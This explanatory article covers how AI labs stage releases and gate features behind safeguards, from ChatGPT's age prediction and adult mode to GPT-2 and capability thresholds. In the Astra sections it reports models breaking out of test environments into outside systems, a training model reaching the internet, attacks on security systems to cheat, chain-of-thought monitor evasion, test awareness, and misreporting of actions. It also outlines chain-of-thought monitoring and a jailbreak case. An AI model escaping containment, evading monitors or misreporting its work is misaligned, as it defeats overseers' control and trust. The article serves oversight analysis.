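# Releasing AI safeguards before sensitive features, and how AI labs handle staff who say the safeguards are not ready

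## What does it mean to release a safeguard before a feature?

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. To keep erotica from children, OpenAI first needed a way to tell adults from minors, and it was building a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would use its under-18 version when the estimate was uncertain, and that adults would have ways to prove their age.

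With many products, AI companies must choose whether to finish and test a safeguard before releasing the feature that makes it necessary, or to release the feature first and add the safeguard later. Employees who build and test safeguards do not always agree with their managers that the safeguards are ready, and some of these disagreements have ended in public disputes and resignations.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that a company takes to prevent a harm. Examples include age estimates, classifiers (programs that sort text or images into acceptable and unacceptable), limits on access, and monitoring of use. A sensitive feature is a product function or model capability that can cause serious harm if it reaches the wrong user or someone misuses it. Erotica and skill at breaking into computers are two examples.

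Gating a feature means releasing it only once a stated condition is met. OpenAI gated its erotica feature, which it called "adult mode". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's adult mode is coming* (2025), the company planned to launch it in early 2026, but only once its age-prediction model proved effective. "Effective" is a loose condition, and a stricter gate would set a number, such as the largest share of minors that the model may mistake for adults.

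A staged rollout is a release to successively larger groups, with pauses between stages to measure the results and decide whether to stop. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes these pauses as time for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. Staging is independent of gating, which means holding a feature back until a condition is met. A company can release a gated feature to everyone on the same day, or it can release in stages without ever having said what result would make it stop.

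### Four orders of release

A safeguard and the feature that needs it can reach users in four orders:

1. The safeguard comes first. OpenAI began to roll out age prediction worldwide in January 2026, when adult mode still had no release date, as The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* reported.
2. Both come together. In November 2019 OpenAI published the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 along with a program for detecting text that GPT-2 had written.
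3. The feature comes first for a vetted group. Earlier in 2019 OpenAI had arranged for four research institutions to study GPT-2 while the public had only smaller versions, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe.
4. The feature comes first for everyone, and the safeguard follows. ChatGPT had been public for more than three years when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, which, as Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported, cuts out romantic language for every under-18 user the company can detect.

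Whether a release counts as "safeguard first" depends on which safeguard and which feature one compares. Almost every product launches with some protections and gains others later. OpenAI, for example, required users to be 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, years before it released ChatGPT for Teens.

Each order has a drawback. When the safeguard comes first, users have to put up with its mistakes before they get the feature. By March 2026 some adults were complaining that ChatGPT had taken them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, and in September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still found no launch date for adult mode. Age prediction had another use in the meantime, since it also limits how much violence and self-harm content minors see. When the feature comes first for everyone, people can be hurt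 before the safeguard arrives. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had it "digitally undress" people in photographs, and Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, relays the criticism that xAI had combined image generation with a large social network without strong safeguards.

Releasing a model to a vetted group works only as long as access stays within that group. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Once other people have copied the weights, a company cannot withdraw the model by switching off its hosted service.

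### The stages of a rollout

Software companies staged their launches long before chatbots existed. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, lists staged rollouts and "canaries under live traffic". A canary is a new version that handles a small part of the real load so that engineers can see whether it fails. The usual pattern for AI safeguards has five stages, though companies merge or skip some of them.

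| Stage | What the company measures | What would stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Errors on examples with known answers; reports from staff who try the product | An error rate above the agreed limit; a serious fault that a tester finds |
| Silent running | How often the safeguard would have acted on real traffic; errors in a sample that people check by hand | Far more interventions than the tests predicted; harmful cases in the sample that the safeguard missed |
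| A small percentage of users | Complaints, appeals, attempts to get round the safeguard | A jump in appeals; an easy workaround |
| Single countries | Errors by language and country; fit with local law | Much worse accuracy in one place; a regulator's objection |
| Everyone | Incidents, results of outside tests, changes in accuracy over time | A serious incident, after which the company must restrict or withdraw the feature |

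Internal tests can lead a company to cancel a release. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) summarises reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned model in September 2026 after tests found that it could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Internal testing is limited, however, because employees differ from the public. AI companies have no 13-year-olds on staff, so an age predictor can pass every internal trial without being tested on the users it is meant to identify.

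Engineers call silent running a shadow deployment. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how this works for a new model. The system copies every incoming request, the existing model answers the original, and the new model processes the copy after the user has a reply. When engineers run a safeguard this way, they record what it would have blocked but let everything through.

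*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports such a trial. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, a new classifier system ran in shadow on the real traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, compared with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for an earlier generation of the classifiers. The flag rate is good evidence about the burden on ordinary users, but not about how many harmful requests slipped past, because nobody knows how many the month's traffic contained. To find missed requests, engineers have to read samples or attack the system themselves.

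In the third stage the safeguard takes effect, and people respond by appealing, complaining or looking for a way round it. Keeping the group small protects the public but also hides rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no case of it. Some companies choose partners for this stage instead of a random slice of users, as OpenAI did with a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), the classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early tests with partners while catching the same number of abusive ones, and OpenAI then offered it to selected organisations first. Each flag in those tests was therefore about twice as likely to be right.

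Companies that stage a release by country usually do so because of local law. The global rollout of age prediction, for example, allowed for a delay in the European Union because of regional requirements. Companies also stage releases by product. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reported that when OpenAI added warnings and suspensions for users who ask ChatGPT for child abuse material, the measures applied to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not to business workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps.

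Full release lets people whom the company did not choose test its safeguards. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media published the results of a test in which its researchers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. In some prompts, they stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated ages but did not move the accounts to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*.

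### Who decides

Launch review is the internal process in which a company decides whether to release a product or model, or extend it to more users. Product managers, engineers, policy staff, safety staff, lawyers and executives may all take part, with different responsibilities. Product teams exist to build products and ship features, according to Google's *Organizational Change Management in SRE*, and Google's own habit is to "launch and iterate". Engineers are responsible for outages, speed and the cost of running a safeguard on every message. Policy staff have to defend the rules to regulators and the public, and lawyers look at liability. Safety staff are blamed for harms that get through but get little credit for the harms they prevent. Executives weigh all of this against revenue and competitors' plans, and they generally make the final decision.

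These are tendencies, and a product manager can be the one who asks for a delay. But complaints also introduce a bias. Adults whom the age model misclassifies as minors have good reason to complain the same day, while minors misclassified as adults have no reason to complain. A team that relies on complaints will therefore hear much more about the first kind of error and feel pressure to loosen the safeguard.

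One remedy is to give the review to people outside the product team. Google set up a group of engineers for this. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, describes them as auditors, go-betweens and gatekeepers for up to 70 launches a week, whose common checklist made their verdicts reproducible. Engineers still tend to sidestep checks they find too burdensome, especially near a deadline, as Merscher records in his notes on Google's handbook. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" outside the company. The board would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering report.

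Google's checklist dealt with reliability, where a server either copes with the load or fails. Harmful behaviour is harder to put on a checklist. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that before the launch, the standard tests looked good and the small group of trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway. Commenting on OpenAI's post-mortem, the programmer Simon Willison said the company's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers (Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI has since promised to block future launches over behaviour problems.

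### Three different objections

An employee who says "this is not ready" may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different answer.

Staff who say a safeguard is not ready may mean that it makes too many mistakes. OpenAI's age system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Staff who object for this reason want a better model or a stricter threshold, and should drop the objection once the error rate is low enough.

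The employee may instead mean that nobody knows how good the safeguard is, because the testing is incomplete. OpenAI conceded, in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had no evaluation tracking excessive agreeableness before the GPT-4o update. Good results on its other tests therefore could not show whether the model was too agreeable. The company can answer this objection by running the missing test, which may well show that the safeguard is good enough.

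No measurement of a safeguard can answer an objection to the feature itself. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode, The Decoder reports. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* quotes a former employee, whom the Financial Times does not name, as saying that AI should not replace friends or family. Even a perfect age check would not answer that argument, which concerns adults.

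In practice, the same person often argues both that the safeguards need more testing and that the product is harmful in principle, and managers can answer the wrong objection. A chart of falling error rates won't persuade someone who thinks the product is harmful in principle, and a manager who treats every request for more testing as hostility to the product will overlook real gaps. It helps to ask objectors what result would change their minds.

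### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

The best-known early case of staged release in AI is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it published the smallest of four versions immediately and the largest nine months later.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
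|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs of all four versions and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The plan was less settled at the start than it appears in the table. OpenAI first withheld the full model and adopted the term "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review noted that summer. Many language researchers disliked the decision to withhold the model. Within days of that decision, Howard (2019) summed up their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, writing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except publicity.

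OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and used each stage to inform the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the scores rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more, but the one it published in November caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. The company said this was too low for the detector to be used alone, but still released the model.

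It also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this is its weakest finding. OpenAI had watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues admit that states and skilled criminals are much harder to observe. The result also doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding it back longer would have achieved less and less. OpenAI had said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, and neither did.

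OpenAI later adopted a policy of iterative deployment, releasing systems early and in steps to learn from real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the caution over GPT-2 as suited to a world in which AI advances in one sudden leap. The company argues that if progress is gradual, deployment helps safety, because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a co-author of the GPT-2 report, has accused the company of rewriting its history. The policy changes the order of release, because a company that relies on real use to discover threats will build some of its safeguards after the feature is out. OpenAI allows exceptions when a model's risks become unacceptable, and may then confine the model to restricted settings or trusted users.

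## How do labs hold back dangerous capabilities until safeguards are ready?

OpenAI chose to build adult mode and could decide when to release it, but a model can become able to break into computers without anyone intending it. Skill at finding security flaws tends to grow with general programming skill, and developers often learn how far it has grown only when they test a trained model. The largest AI companies therefore have policies that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards.

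### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In each field OpenAI distinguishes a High level, at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from a Critical level, at which it could open new ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Staff and outside experts evaluate the model. They run automated tests and have specialists try it on realistic tasks.
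2. They compare the results with the definition of the threshold. The definitions are in words, so this takes judgement.
3. OpenAI applies the safeguards for that level. At High, it must sufficiently minimise the risks before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans a release.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.
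5. OpenAI releases the model, either to everyone or to selected users, and continues to monitor it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The company's policy post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that OpenAI "may" review its decisions with the group, not that it always will.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the 2025 version, when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to meet one standard against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

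Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert score below each level because a model may improve between rounds of tests. When a model reaches a critical level, its developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could automate AI research.

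### A precaution for Claude Opus 4

All of this assumes that a company can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not tell when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, but it had not established that the model had this ability either.

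Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Opus 4 and continued evaluating the model afterwards. It checked that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at ASL-2. For Opus 4, it used real-time classifiers that block answers about such weapons, like those Sharma and colleagues had described earlier that year. It also tightened security around the weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model and staff would have a chance to notice.

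Anthropic applied the protections because its tests no longer showed that the model was safe, without waiting for tests to show that it was dangerous. The reasoning is that an unnecessary safeguard uses computing power and blocks some harmless biology questions, but the company can relax it later. It cannot undo harm that a missing safeguard would have prevented.

A company can take this precaution only if it has already built the safeguards, since otherwise the doubt would force it to delay the launch. As with GPT-2, a lack of known misuse afterwards is weak evidence that the precaution worked.

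### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic began to vary the safeguards by customer. In April it had announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, would go only to selected companies through Project Glasswing, to give them time to improve their defences. In June it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions in September.

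The split lets most customers use the model's other abilities while a small group gets the dangerous ones. But the public version still has the hacking skill, and only the safeguards stop customers from misusing it. A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, therefore matters more for Fable than for a weaker model.

A reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension three days after its launch. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news report by The Geek, says it had 90 minutes to do so.

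Anthropic suspended Fable under a government order but disputed the reason. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. It also doubted that any developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

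The two sides applied different standards. Anthropic judged its safeguards by whether anyone could defeat them broadly, whereas the government, if Anthropic understood it correctly, acted on a single narrow bypass. Almost any public model would fail the government's standard. Anthropic's standard is easier to meet, but a narrow bypass can still do damage if it exposes a serious flaw. Outsiders cannot judge how serious this bypass was, because the description of the demonstration comes from Anthropic.

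The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's ordinary products, while Mythos 5 returned only to vetted US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to The Geek, Politico reported that Anthropic had agreed to do more to detect risks, to cooperate with the government on new releases and to report malicious activity. Anthropic may have agreed to those terms because officials had found a real gap in the safeguards, or simply because it needed a settlement.

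### Astra reaches the Critical level

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August it was testing a much stronger model, Astra, and was already under pressure over security. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some research that involved running code or using the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

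On 7 August the company announced that, as of the night before, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
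- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI took precautions because of the doubt. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, that is, to carry out tasks with software tools.

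OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. On 18 August, many Astra projects were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

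On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

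OpenAI announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. Its framework allows the release of a model rated Critical once OpenAI judges that it has sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Most customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full capabilities.

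OpenAI says it had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra exceeding its instructions. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. Other safeguards, such as classifiers outside the model, are there to catch some of the rest. To test whether Astra would exceed its instructions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

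The zero is less reassuring in light of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later. It reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without showing it. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. OpenAI answers that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that overall Astra broke security restrictions less often than the older model.

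Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt customers by mistaking legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but in programs that call the model through OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops.

### Another pause, and a shelved model

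Incidents continued despite the stricter controls. On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) is less definite. It said in mid-November that the company had "only recently" resumed training, without internet access for the models.

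In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned October release that had done badly in internal tests. The company said the training halt did not affect this model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI shelved the model because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions honestly and staying within its instructions, and because it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the interview.

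Sam Altman called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Jain's reasons also concern the model's behavior. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the Critical level, so a capability threshold alone would not have stopped its successor.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. OpenAI reported that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, as thezvi notes. This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved version 6.1. OpenAI may have a good reason to treat the two differently, since omitting an obstacle is milder than misreporting an action, but an outsider cannot tell from these statements how honest a model has to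 be for OpenAI to release it. OpenAI also found that 6.2 was easier to jailbreak in some respects and adjusted what the model refuses to do.

### Restricted access for security work

Defending software takes many of the same skills as attacking it, so OpenAI lets vetted security workers use capabilities that it withholds from the public. Its Daybreak programme for these workers has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity, for authorised work such as developing attacks to test a client's systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists the controls: identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use, and legal declarations by the customer.

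OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference for requests of this kind. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that this tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and said it planned to widen access.

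Restricted access gives defenders a head start if they use it to repair software. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few Daybreak Red customers, and planned to extend it to the rest of that tier over the following weeks. OpenAI had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla had begun to publish repairs. OpenAI tightened access again with GPT-6.2 Astra. At launch, it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller group with separate Daybreak Red approval.

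### Companies grade their own tests

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the main tests of Astra, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It has a strong commercial interest in the outcome. Phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "sufficiently minimize" could be interpreted leniently, though OpenAI gave Astra the more serious rating and accepted weeks of delay.

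OpenAI can also change its rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk did not rise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 while it was still assessing Astra. OpenAI says the new version will build on the old one and cover more of the training process. OpenAI also has legal duties under the European Union's AI Act. It has a separate policy for models that fall under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, with definitions of catastrophic risk that may differ from the legal ones.

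Outside testers sometimes disagree with the company and with each other. OpenAI's tests showed little change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi. On cyber skills, the AI Security Institute placed the model among the best, but the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. These disagreements matter most when a model is close to a threshold.

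On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements to bring in outside assessors from four independent research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. The agreements came one day before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for the assessors to influence it much. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

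OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

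### Models that never leave the company

Limits on customers' access don't restrict what a model does inside the company that built it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and one of the models involved had not been released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was rated High, and at that level the framework's duty to minimise risks applies to deployment. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

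OpenAI has since added controls that apply before any release. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review when a model moved from research to internal use, and again when it moved to outside customers. It was also training its most advanced models without live internet access, and had built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家 reported.

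These controls have to work on increasingly capable models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also the first model OpenAI released to customers with a High rating for AI self-improvement, so it can do more of the company's own research. OpenAI warns that such a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment. The damage might look like ordinary work and weaken the safeguards for later models.

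Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say some employees at both companies doubt that the newest models can be released safely at all. One response under debate is to keep those models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

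In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and cited its own 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It later delayed new advanced models' pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, by six weeks. Its spokesperson told Mills that such a delay had allowed more work on security, and the company said that no security incident had prompted the decision, as InfoCom relays from TechCrunch.

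## What happened to ChatGPT's age prediction and planned adult mode?

OpenAI announced age prediction in September 2025, a month before Altman promised erotica. The feature was first meant to protect teenagers, which the company was under pressure to do because of a lawsuit over a boy's death.

### The Raine lawsuit and the teen safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, took his own life in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed the lawsuits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

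A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company promised parental controls within a month. It also planned to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In OpenAI's tests, these models had followed its safety rules more consistently.

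Age prediction followed on 16 September. OpenAI described it as a long-term project in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It said parental controls would be the most reliable protection for families until age prediction was ready.

On the same day, Altman (2025) explained the reasoning in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, but wanted adults to have as much freedom as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. For example, he thought ChatGPT should provide flirtatious talk to adults who asked for it, but not to teenagers. OpenAI could apply both rules only if it could tell adults from teenagers, so age prediction was also a way to loosen the rules for adults. Michigan Public (2024) had already reported in May 2024 that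 OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica and other explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts".

OpenAI launched the parental controls on 29 September. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and ChatGPT then reduces violent, sexual and other sensitive content for the teenager. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off voice, memory and image generation. The teenager can end the link, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

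The controls also introduced alerts for parents, which OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes. When the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small, trained team reviews the case. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI expected some false alarms and considered them better than staying silent.

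Parental controls protect only teenagers whose families link accounts. Age prediction was meant to reach the others, including those who had given a false date of birth.

### A promise of erotica by December

On 14 October OpenAI presented its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside researchers in fields such as psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. Some of them had already advised the company on which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts. The council had no power to block a product. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

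Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December. He had given employees no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Futurism, drawing on the same reporting, writes that the promise also surprised many executives. It is unclear whether Altman had asked the council about erotica beforehand.

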